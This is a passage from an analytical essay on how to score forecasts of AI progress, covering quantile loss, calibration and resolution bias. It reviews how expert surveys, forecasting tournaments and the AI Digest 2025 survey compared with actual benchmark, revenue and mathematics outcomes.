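The very sure forecaster loses most on the 25th percentile, because the outcome fell well below a value it was given a 75% chance of exceeding. The very unsure forecaster does worst, even though the outcome fell well inside the range, because the range was so wide. When the outcome lies between the 25th and 75th percentiles, the losses on those two percentiles add up to a quarter of the distance between them.

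Quantile losses are in the units of the question, so adding them across unlike questions makes no sense. On RE-Bench the median forecast was 1.1 and the outcome was 1.13, a loss of 0.015. That is far below the loss of 3.55 on SWE-bench Verified, mostly because RE-Bench scores are small numbers. In a sum, the loss on a question about revenue in dollars would far outweigh both. *QuantSightBench* (2026), a test of language models on numerical forecasts, takes logarithms before scoring, so that being wrong by a factor of two adds about the same loss for thousands as for billions.

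### Calibration and coverage

Researchers often draw a calibration curve to see what kind of mistakes a forecaster makes, which a low average score doesn't show. They sort the forecasts into groups by stated probability, such as all those near 30%, and plot how often the events in each group happened. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal, with events forecast at 30% happening 30% of the time. Points below the diagonal mean that events happened less often than the forecaster predicted.

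These curves need a lot of data. If a forecaster correctly gives each of ten events an 80% chance, there is still about a 12% chance that six or fewer of them will happen.

A forecast can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, one of 100 cardinals in a conclave will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but tells us nothing about who will win. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest. This forecast is better but less well calibrated, because one in five of the 10% forecasts came true. The Brier score correctly ranks the second forecaster ahead, with 0.0085 against 0.0099 for the first.

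MacKay describes a formula that shows where the difference comes from. If a share f of all the events happened, then:

average Brier score = f(1 − f) − discrimination + miscalibration

Here f(1 − f) is the score for giving every event the overall rate, f, as its probability. Discrimination measures how much the frequency of events differs between the forecaster's groups, and miscalibration is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and its actual frequency. The second forecaster's score is 0.0099 − 0.0019 + 0.0005 = 0.0085, so picking out the front-runners improved the score nearly four times as much as poor calibration worsened it.

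The simplest check on numerical forecasts is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside a stated range. The range from the 25th to the 75th percentile should contain half of the outcomes. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, an early study by Dillon for the research group Rethink Priorities, found that this range contained only 2 of 16. If the questions were independent and the forecasts well calibrated, two or fewer outcomes would fall inside the range about once in 480 tries. The forecasters were overconfident but not clearly biased in either direction, since eight outcomes showed faster or less safe progress than predicted and eight showed the reverse. Both outcomes inside the range were counts of papers published on a topic, which probably follow a steadier trend than most things in AI.

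Coverage alone is easy to game. *QuantSightBench* points out that a range from minus infinity to plus infinity always contains the answer. Coverage is therefore best used with a score that also takes the width of the range into account, such as the quantile loss.

### Better than whom?

Whether a Brier score of 0.10 is good depends on how often the forecast event happens, even though lower scores are better. In a town where it rains on half of all days, someone who always forecasts the long-run rate of rain scores 0.25, so 0.10 would be impressive. In a town where it rains one day in ten, the same method scores 0.09, so a forecaster who scores 0.10 has done slightly worse than someone using only the long-run rate. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn that scores are directly comparable only when they come from exactly the same set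 of questions.

One solution is to compare forecasters' scores with the score of a baseline forecast. Meteorologists use a skill score, which is the share of the distance between the baseline's score and a perfect score that the forecaster covers. A perfect Brier score is 0, so a score of 0.20 against a baseline of 0.25 gives a skill score of 20%. For AI benchmarks, natural baselines are no change and a continuation of the recent trend. The choice matters because beating the trend takes some insight, whereas almost anyone can beat a forecast of no change when benchmark scores rise every year.

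The other solution is to compare forecasters with each other. Metaculus's Peer score is 100 times the average amount by which someone's log score exceeds those of everyone else on the same question. If 2.3% and 8.6% were the only two forecasts of Olympiad gold, their Peer scores would be −132 and +132. A hard question lowers everyone's log score, so its difficulty cancels out. But a positive Peer score shows only that someone did better than the other forecasters on average, and everyone, including that person, may have been far off.

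Comparisons also go wrong if people answer different questions or answer at different times. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), a running test of AI forecasting systems, requires every system to answer every question and fills in any gaps with a standard forecast, so that no system gains by skipping hard questions. Differences in timing are harder to deal with. While AI Digest was collecting forecasts for 2025, OpenAI announced its o3 model, and the highest known score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 55.0% to 71.7%. People who answered after the announcement had a much easier task.

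Even when two forecasters answer the same questions, the less accurate one can score better by luck. MacKay considers events with a 50% chance of happening. A forecaster who is always off by ten percentage points has a 16% chance of beating someone who knows the true probabilities after 100 questions, and about a 2% chance after 400. When two people's forecasts typically differ by ten points, their average Brier scores over 100 questions must differ by more than 0.02 before the gap is convincing. Few surveys about AI have 100 questions with known answers.

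### Benchmarks that rise together

AI forecasts contain even less information than the number of questions suggests, because MacKay's figures assume that the questions are independent and AI questions are often related. A stronger model often sets records in programming, mathematics and computer use at the same time, so someone who underestimated one of these will probably have underestimated the others. Some questions are also logically connected. For example, an AI can't score 90% on a benchmark without also passing 80%.

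Suppose that the scores on n questions all have variance σ² and that every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of the average score is then:

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

For independent questions, the variance of the mean would be σ²/n, so n correlated questions are equivalent to only n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones. With ten questions and a correlation ρ of 0.5, this is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. Adding more questions with the same correlation hardly helps, since a hundred are equivalent to 1.98 independent questions and no number is equivalent to more than 2.

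The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration, and the real figure will vary between sets of questions. But a single year's benchmarks may be closer to one or two observations of how fast AI is progressing than to ten separate tests of forecasting skill.

Correlation between questions also makes a contest easier to win by gambling. Someone who assumes fast progress on every question will finish near the top in a fast year and near the bottom in a slow one, while a careful forecaster who allows for both will finish somewhere in between. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted trying to "maximize my probability of winning" instead of the accuracy of each answer. The top AI forecaster in a single year may therefore have gambled and been lucky, so results from several separate years are better evidence of skill. Metaculus gives less weight to tournament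 questions that are highly correlated with others.

### Deadlines that have not passed

Many AI forecasting questions are about whether something will happen by a certain date. A "yes" can be recorded as soon as the event happens, but a "no" usually has to wait until the deadline. If someone scores the resolved questions before all the deadlines have passed, the share of "yes" outcomes will therefore be higher than in the full set.

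Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of 100 milestones a 40% chance of being met by the end of 2030. By the end of 2027, perhaps 20 have been met and the other 80 are still open. If we score only the 20 resolved questions, the forecaster seems to have badly underestimated AI, having given 40% to events that all occurred. By the end of 2030, about 40 milestones will have been met and 60 will not, so the full set of forecasts will be well calibrated.

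*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) tested this with a simulation of 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the true probability of each. The forecasts looked too low at every date before the last deadline. The effect also appeared in Metaculus data covering 2,018 finished questions on all sorts of topics. Only 35 of them had resolved before a deadline that was still in the future, but including them raised the frequency of "yes" outcomes, at any given forecast, by about 1.5 percentage points. Both the share of such questions and the bias are likely to be much larger in a set of long-range AI forecasts.

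Dillon's study shows how misleading it can be to judge forecasts only by the questions that have resolved. Of 41 questions about when an AI milestone would be met, seven had resolved, six of them earlier than predicted, which on its own looks like strong evidence that forecasters expected progress to be too slow. Dillon then included the open questions and found that forecasters had given five milestones at least a 75% chance of having happened by that time, but only two had. If anything, forecasters had expected progress to be too fast, though one of the other three milestones may have been met without anyone recording it.

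The tournament's question about the year AI would first win Olympiad gold raises the same issue, because it had a final answer in 2025 only because AI succeeded. Scoring the 2.3% and 8.6% forecasts of success by 2025 is fair, provided we would have been just as likely to score them after a failure.

Lehmann's remedy is to leave out every question whose deadline has not passed, even if the answer is already known. This discards data, so it is better to ask people for a separate probability for each year, which can be scored fairly when that year ends. Metaculus corrects for the problem in its public track record.

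Record scores on benchmarks create a similar problem because they can only go up. Before December, a forecast of that month's record can be proved too low but not too high, since the record may still rise. For example, AI Digest's mid-year review, *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), reported that an AI had already passed the median human expert on RE-Bench.

### Questions that nobody can settle

Some forecasting questions still have no clear answer after their deadline. Open Philanthropy (2023), a grant-maker, found that 69 of the 111 questions about AI progress it had commissioned in 2019 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023, though some of the others may not have been due. Someone told Dillon they planned to settle up to 40 overdue AI questions on Metaculus within weeks, but Dillon noted 18 months later that this had not happened.

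Benchmarks often make forecasts hard to score. RE-Bench has a maximum score of about 2.0, according to AI Digest, so once models approach it, we can't tell a forecast of much faster progress from one of slightly faster progress. Developers may also stop reporting results on a benchmark that their models have nearly mastered, leaving the official record below what the best model could do. Dillon found cases in which a score had barely improved because apparently nobody had tried, and one in which researchers had met the technical conditions but had not submitted the work to a journal, which the question required.

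Other questions depend on categories that a company controls. AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would report a model with a cybersecurity risk of "Medium or higher" before safety measures. If OpenAI abolished the "Medium" category, the organisers would have to discard the question or guess what the company would have said under the old system, and neither would test what people were trying to forecast.

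Discarding questions can bias the results. AI has often improved faster than people expected on benchmarks that hit their ceiling, so removing those benchmarks excludes some forecasts that underestimated progress. Removing benchmarks that nobody attempted excludes some forecasts that overestimated it.

Wrongly judged outcomes also distort scores. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% when an AI search tool decides the outcomes. If an event happens but is marked as not having happened, a forecaster who gave it 99.9% receives a log-score penalty of 6.9, ten times the penalty for saying 50%. If 1% of outcomes are judged wrongly, even a forecaster who is certain would get the best average score by saying 99%.

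## How did forecasts made before 2025 turn out?

### The 2016 researcher survey

The oldest large set of expert AI forecasts that we can now check comes from AI Impacts' first survey, run in 2016. It had 352 respondents, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The survey covered human-level AI in general and 32 narrow milestones, such as folding laundry, winning at the video game StarCraft and writing a *New York Times* bestseller. For each milestone, respondents estimated the number of years until it had a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced labs could reach the milestone in less than a year if it chose to.

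In February 2023, six and a half years after the survey, a forecasting researcher judged that AI had met 10 of the 32 milestones, with a 90% range of 7 to 15. The definition of "feasible" gives a lab up to a year to do the work, so the fair comparison is with the number respondents expected after five and a half years, which the researcher estimated by eye at about nine. Interpolating linearly between the three median answers for each milestone and adding up the 32 probabilities at 5.5 years gives 9.2.

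Nine expected and ten met is a very good result for a survey about a fast-moving technology. It looks less good when we ask which milestones AI met:

| Chance respondents gave of feasibility within 5.5 years | Milestones | Met |
|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |
| 50–89% | 7 | 3 |
| 10–49% | 20 | 6 |
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 |

The researchers surveyed thought AI was at least as likely as not to meet eight of the milestones, but it had met only four of them. The other four were StarCraft, the mobile game Angry Birds, playing Atari games after 20 minutes of practice, and folding laundry. AI had also met six milestones that they thought it was less likely than not to meet. It could write simple Python code, answer open-ended questions, answer questions with no settled answer, transcribe speech in a noisy room, explain its own moves in a game, and turn a photograph into a video. They expected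 too much progress in games and robotics and too little in language, and these errors roughly cancelled out in the total.

The respondents' average Brier score was 0.21, which is better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. But AI met 31% of the milestones, and saying 31% for every milestone would have scored 0.215, almost the same. Under the formula MacKay describes for splitting up the score, the respondents gained 0.030 by telling likely milestones from unlikely ones but lost 0.026 through miscalibration, mostly because milestones recorded at 10% happened 30% of the time. Part of that miscalibration comes from the scoring method, which rounded each probability down to the nearest of the three levels. Using the straight-line probabilities instead gives a score of 0.22, which is no better.

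The respondents deserve credit for getting the general pace right, since nobody in 2016 knew that the right overall figure was 31%. Their score would have been worse if they had expected every milestone to take one and a half times as long (0.26) or two-thirds as long (0.29). This suggests that AI researchers in 2016 had a decent sense of how fast the field would move overall, but not much sense of which areas would advance.

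The verdicts are uncertain. When readers objected to two of them, the scorer reversed both, and the Brier score worsened from 0.19 to 0.21. One concerned StarCraft, where the AI system AlphaStar had beaten 99.8% of human players but not the best. Others remained disputed. Another person scoring the same survey thought AI could not yet transcribe speech well enough, but the scorer replied that the milestone required only the standard of a typical person, not a professional. Microsoft's Bing chatbot came out slightly too late to count. Including it would have added an eleventh milestone and raised the score to 0.24, barely better than giving every milestone a 50% chance.

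Respondents gave the Angry Birds milestone a high chance of being feasible by then, and it probably was, but no lab seemed to be seriously trying. The scorer could only count what labs had done in public, so the count of ten is probably too low. If labs could have met several more of the milestones on request, then the 2016 researchers underestimated the pace of progress, and the close match between the nine milestones expected and the ten counted is partly an accident.

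The survey's forecasts also looked better in February 2023 than they do now. Respondents had given four milestones less than a 10% chance, and in 2023 all four counted as good forecasts because none had happened. Two were about mathematics. Respondents gave AI a 50% chance of winning the Putnam competition, a notoriously hard contest for university students, by 2051. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's Putnam problems. Respondents also gave AI a 50% chance of proving and generating theorems of the highest standard by 2066, and a 90% chance by 2106. AI still may not choose its own theorems as well as the best mathematicians do, but by late 2026 it had proved several that mathematicians had wanted proved for decades.

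### The 2022 and 2023 surveys

AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with 738 respondents. Many of the narrow milestones were the same, and respondents changed their forecasts for some of them. The median forecast for when AI could answer open-ended questions well fell from ten years away in 2016 to about three years away in 2022, or around 2025. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

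Forecasting a future date for something AI can already do is harder to excuse than being a few years late on ChatGPT. One of the two people who scored the 2016 survey found that many milestones AI had met before the 2022 survey went out still had median dates in the future, when the correct answer was zero years. Both scorers had judged the 2016 forecasts favourably, but after seeing the 2022 answers, the second decided that the experts had probably been lucky the first time.

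Some respondents may not have known what AI could already do because the field is large, and a researcher who works on computer vision may not have kept up with machine translation or game playing. Others might have held AI to a higher standard than the scorer did, or felt silly entering zero for something AI could already do. These explanations don't make the forecasts much more reliable. If experts don't know what AI can do today, they will tend to predict its next advances too late.

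The October 2023 survey took place fourteen months after the previous one. AI Impacts reports that expected times to human-level performance fell by one to five decades between the two. The 50% date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047, and the 50% date for machines doing every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116. The gap between the task and occupation dates comes mostly from how the questions were framed. A forecaster who uses information well would rarely revise a date by 13 years in only 14 months, because that requires very unexpected news, which ChatGPT and GPT-4 presumably were. AI Impacts had also widened its invitations from two publication venues to six, so part of the shift could come from asking different people.

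Forecast dates for many narrow milestones also moved earlier. In 2016 the median respondent gave AI a 50% chance of writing a bestselling novel by 2046, and in 2023 that date was about 2030. Grace and colleagues found that respondents gave AI at least even odds of reaching several milestones by 2028, including building a payment-processing website from scratch, producing a song that passes for a new one by a popular musician, and downloading and fine-tuning a language model (training it further for some purpose) without human help.

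By the end of 2025, coding agents could build the website and do the fine-tuning. Whether AI has met the song milestone is harder to judge. Commercial generators were making complete, polished songs in 2024, but the milestone requires a song that experienced listeners would mistake for a particular artist's work. Testing that takes an experiment few people have a reason to run.

AI met at least two milestones before their 50% dates, but that doesn't show the forecasts were too slow, because about half of a good forecaster's milestones should arrive early. Many of the 2023 survey's 39 narrow milestones had dates well beyond 2026 and can't be scored fairly yet. Calling that survey slow because of the milestones AI has already met would repeat the mistake of scoring only the questions that resolve early. The 2022 survey's failure is clearer because it predicted a future date for a capability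 that AI already had, and no later event can make that forecast correct.

### December 2024: an open problem by 2054

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024, with 1,580 respondents. The median forecast for when AI would solve an open math problem on the level of a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

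Twenty-one months later, in September 2026, an AI from OpenAI solved the Millennium Prize Problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. In November, AI was also used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize Problem and perhaps the most famous open question in mathematics.

A median forecast of 2054 still leaves some chance of an earlier date. If the chance of success were the same every year and the cumulative chance reached 50% after 30 years, the chance within the first 21 months would be about 4%. Most respondents presumably expected the yearly chance to start low and grow as AI improved, so the typical respondent probably gave success in 2026 a lower chance than that. One event this unlikely would not prove much, but this was the third time that researchers' forecasts about mathematics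 had been off by decades, after the Putnam and theorem forecasts of 2016. AI also passed the milestone clearly, going from solving no such problem to solving two within about three months.

Another forecast from the same period turned out better. In late 2024, 225 people on Metaculus gave a median probability of 40% to the question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* This sounds far bolder than the researchers' forecast of 2054, but it doesn't necessarily show that the online crowd understood AI better than they did.

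The crowd, however, was forecasting whether AI would solve a problem before human mathematicians did, not when. Humans had solved only one of the seven since 2000. Suppose that humans solve one every 24 years on average, and that AI has a constant yearly chance of solving one, which adds up to 50% by 2054. AI would then solve one first about 36% of the time. So the crowd could have agreed with the researchers about the date and still have given almost the same answer. Its forecast held up better largely because a forecaster can be very wrong about when two things will happen and still be roughly right about which comes first.

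### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

Forecasts of a benchmark score on a fixed date leave much less room for dispute afterward. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, arranged a contest for such forecasts in 2021. Forecasters on Hypermind, a prediction platform with cash prizes, predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks for June of each of the next four years.

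Forecasters greatly underestimated progress on MATH, a collection of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. In 2021 the best model solved about 7% of them, and forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. Steinhardt thought at the time that the 2025 figure was surprisingly high. In June 2022 Google announced Minerva, a model that scored 50.3%, nearly the score forecasters had expected for June 2025.

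Steinhardt's forecasters were also too low on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 academic and professional subjects, where they expected 57.1% and the best model scored 67.5%. They were close on a test of recognising actions in videos. On the fourth benchmark, which measures whether an image classifier still works when someone has altered the images to fool it, they expected 70.4% and the best result was 66.6%. Like the researchers of 2016, they expected too little from language models and slightly too much elsewhere, but this time the underestimates were too large for the overestimates to cancel out.

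Steinhardt then compared types of forecaster on the two language benchmarks for June 2023. The Metaculus crowd did best, just ahead of Steinhardt. Hypermind's AI experts came next, with central estimates similar to Steinhardt's but ranges that were too narrow. Hypermind's generalists came last because they again expected too little progress. This ranking is weak evidence because the two benchmarks tend to rise together, and by then everyone had seen what happened with MATH. Still, generalists also finished behind people who knew the subject in a much larger contest that was already under way.

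### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters and half were domain experts.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the organisers ran the tournament in stages to see whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone debated again and submitted new forecasts. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy and also rewarded people for writing explanations that made other participants more accurate.

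*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither group had persuaded the other to change its views substantially. Their forecasts stayed distinct, which makes the two groups easier to compare.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. For four AI questions, the Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability that each group had assigned to the actual outcome. Two of these questions again use MATH and MMLU. The third uses QuALITY, a multiple-choice test of understanding long passages, and the fourth is about the Olympiad gold medal.

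| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. Participants had time to take the surprising result on MATH into account, because Google announced Minerva in the month the tournament began and they could revise their forecasts until the end of October.

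If the percentages are the chances each group gave to a benchmark score at least as high as the one a model eventually reached, the average of 24.6% should be compared with about 50%, not 100%, even though the scores were reached. Nobody could have picked those exact scores as thresholds in advance, so a well-calibrated forecaster's percentages should be spread evenly between 0% and 100% over many questions. The same reasoning applies to the year of the Olympiad gold.

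If the four questions were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would average as low as the superforecasters' 9.7% about once in 1,000 tries, and as low as the experts' 24.6% about once in 25. But AI's results on different tests tend to improve together, and if these four were perfectly correlated, the chances would be about one in ten and one in four. The actual chances are somewhere in between. The superforecasters almost certainly underestimated AI. The domain experts probably did too, but bad luck could explain much of their record.

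Participants who gave low forecasts for the cost of the most expensive AI training run expected it to be less than $40 million in 2024 and less than $110 million in 2030. They argued that costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years, that companies were cutting back, and that cheaper computing and better algorithms would offset the growth in model size. These arguments were reasonable in 2022, but in April 2023 OpenAI's chief executive said that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million.

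### Why the experts' lead on AI disappeared in the overall scores

The experts did better on all four AI questions, but over all 38 questions in the tournament, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields had nearly identical accuracy. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant.

This is partly because these four AI questions were only about a tenth of the total. Even if the experts had led by a full standard deviation on them and been level on everything else, their overall lead would have been about 0.1 standard deviations, which is too small to detect with this amount of data. Many of the other questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Almost everyone gave those events a low probability and scored well, so the groups' scores on these questions differed little.

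The experts also lost ground elsewhere, most visibly on climate technology:

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The experts and the superforecasters were both too optimistic, the experts more so. The experts' forecast for carbon capture was 60 times the actual figure, and the superforecasters' was 32 times the actual figure.

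One simple explanation for these results is that experts expected more technological change than superforecasters did, whatever the technology. This would have helped them on AI, which advanced quickly, and hurt them on hydrogen and carbon capture, which barely advanced. If that's right, the AI results are weaker evidence of special insight than they seem, because anyone who expected rapid progress in everything would also have beaten the superforecasters on AI. But the people who forecast hydrogen prices may not have been the same people who knew about machine learning, and the AI specialists may have had good reasons for their higher forecasts. There were too few questions to tell which explanation is right.

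The draw is therefore very weak evidence about whom to trust on AI. It averages results across subjects where the two groups had different strengths, and the organisers chose the mix of subjects. The experts would probably have won comfortably if there had been twenty questions about AI benchmarks and two about nuclear weapons, and would probably have lost if there had been a long list of questions about green technology.

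### Beaten by a straight line

The organisers compared the participants with simpler baselines, including a sample of educated members of the public. The public did much worse, with an average score 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's. In a normal distribution, that is the distance from the 50th percentile to about the 3rd.

After four months of writing and debating their forecasts, individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat either of two mechanical rules: predict no change, or predict that the trend will continue. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that the questions suited these rules. "No change" is nearly always right when the question is whether a rare disaster will happen within two years, and it is hard to beat for quantities that move slowly. A trend line does well when the trend continues.

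AI benchmark scores are neither rare events nor slow-moving quantities, so the no-change rule's success across all 38 questions is no reason to use it for AI. Participants who expected AI progress to slow might have done better by extending a straight trend line through the last few scores, but the published summary gives only the comparison across all questions.

Combining the forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing the right type of forecaster. The median of the participants' answers was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. That difference was more than five times the largest gap between the groups. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend.

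A median forecast can be more accurate than the average individual forecast because some people guess too high and others too low. If three people forecast the price of hydrogen at $2, $5 and $11, and the real price turns out to be $7.50, their errors are $5.50, $2.50 and $3.50, an average of about $3.80. The median forecast of $5 is off by only $2.50. If they had forecast $2, $3 and $4, all too low, the median would have been no better than the average individual.

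The AI questions look more like the second case. The percentages in the AI table are group forecasts, so they already include any benefit from pooling, yet the superforecasters' final forecast was only 2.3% for an Olympiad gold that AI won three years later. Adding more superforecasters would not have changed that figure much. To do better, the group would have needed members who thought the gold was more likely. The third stage of the tournament brought in some by adding experts, but the superforecasters barely changed their forecasts after hearing from them.

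Most of the tournament's questions remain open, and the next large batch resolves in 2030. One of these is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about advanced AI since the 1990s, will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%. The organisers found no correlation between people's accuracy so far and their views on the long-run risks, so the 38 resolved questions don't show which forecast is more likely to be right.

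## How accurate are forecasts made one or two years ahead?

Someone forecasting a year ahead can start from current scores and recent trends, without a theory of where AI is heading. AI Digest's survey for 2025 is the best test of how well this works, because its 421 respondents gave numerical forecasts for a date that has now passed.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Respondents forecast the best scores on five benchmarks. Three were RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld. The others were Cybench, a set of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions, and FrontierMath, several hundred extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Respondents also forecast the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Epoch AI gives the results:

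| Question | Value at the time of the survey | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. It was 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, 13 points too low on OSWorld and 20 points too low on Cybench. A forecast of no change would have been much further off, by 26 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 39 to 48 points on Cybench, OSWorld and FrontierMath.

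The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best known score from 2% to 24%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual score, and the median made afterwards was about 10% above it, so the errors largely cancelled out. The later forecasters also had a misleading starting point, because the 24% came from OpenAI's own tests. Epoch AI, whose tests decided the outcome, measured o3 at about 18.7%.

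Some outcomes are uncertain too. The RE-Bench score comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, months after people made their forecasts, and Epoch AI raised the final score from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis. A five-point gap between forecast and outcome is therefore weak evidence that the forecast was wrong.

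Half of the respondents thought machines would outperform people at every task by 2030, and another 40% thought this would happen by 2040. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an "extremely bad" outcome like human extinction. Even so, the respondents did not, on balance, overestimate benchmark scores. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than the rest and were slightly less accurate, but the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

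More than a third of respondents also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges contained it, with a low of 70% on Cybench. They were much better calibrated than the ranges in the early Metaculus forecasts that Dillon studied, which were far too narrow. But because benchmark scores tend to rise together, one unexpectedly fast or slow year could have made most of the ranges wrong at once.

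A few dozen people explained their forecasts. On Cybench, some said the tasks sounded hard, without extrapolating from existing trends. Others expected labs to avoid reporting high scores because a model that is good at breaking into computers would attract scrutiny. This second argument, which was about what companies would publish rather than what AI could do, turned out to be wrong.

Respondents argued that labs were working hard to raise scores on SWE-bench Verified in particular, and that benchmark scores usually climb quickly once they pass the middle of the range. Epoch AI thinks both arguments were broadly right and is puzzled that the best score stopped near 81%. Together, the models it has tested have solved 87% of the problems, about six points more than the best single score.

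### Risk levels and revenue

Respondents did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. Some were about the risk levels OpenAI assigns to its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the level for cybersecurity would rise from low to medium, a 65% chance of the same rise for model autonomy, and a 30% chance that the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high. All three rises happened. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, but three related questions are too few to judge forecasting skill. A fourth question, about AI's ability to persuade people, couldn't be scored because OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025.

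A model met OpenAI's rule for the weapons category if it could either help an expert develop a new kind of threat or give meaningful help to someone with basic training who wanted to create a threat. Many respondents thought the first was too difficult, and Epoch AI agrees. These respondents also doubted that a model would do the second, but GPT-5.2 seems to have done so.

The largest error was on revenue, which was almost twice the median forecast. Few respondents seem to have misunderstood the word "annualised". Of 33 written explanations, nine clearly used the right meaning, two clearly used the wrong one, and the rest were vague.

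An outdated starting value probably contributed more to the error. AI Digest gave respondents a baseline of $4.7 billion, which used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had annualised revenue of about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the baseline, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion. By this estimate, the old figure explains about 40% of the error. The rest comes from underestimating growth, since many respondents had assumed revenue would double or triple in a year and it rose 4.8-fold.

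By contrast, they overestimated the shift in public opinion. The median respondent expected the share of Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem to rise from about 0.4% to 2%, but it reached only about 0.6%.

Forecasters predicted much higher revenue for 2026, but most of their forecasts were still too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, but Todd reports that the two companies had already reached $100 billion by July. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the 2025 survey, predicted $110 billion for December 2026 with xAI included, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th percentile of $300 billion.

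Cotra's median forecast of $110 billion contains an arithmetic error. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called it roughly a fivefold increase, in line with the growth in 2025, but it is only 3.6 times the December 2025 figure of $30.5 billion. A fivefold increase would be more than $150 billion. Todd forecast $225 billion but now thinks that may be too high.

AI Digest's second survey, for 2026, closed on 25 January. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the survey again covers benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion, and adds a question on "uplift", or how much AI boosts people's work. The forecasts are for the end of the year, so nobody can score the whole set fairly yet.

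### The expert panel's forecasts for 2026

The members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected slower progress than AI Digest's respondents did, and their forecasts were less accurate. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, forecast that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026, and most panelists forecast a lower one. The best score was already about 40% at the end of 2025 and had reached 94% by September 2026.

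The median forecast among AI Digest's respondents was 40% for the end of 2025, and most respondents answered more than half a year before the panel did. The panelists had more information and a later deadline, yet most gave lower figures. Recruiting prominent experts did not help on this question.

The panel's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, proved too low even sooner. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard section to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

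A reader pointed out that the hard section had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% is five problems. Before GPT-5.2, the top four models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 therefore added only two problems to those that AI systems had already solved.

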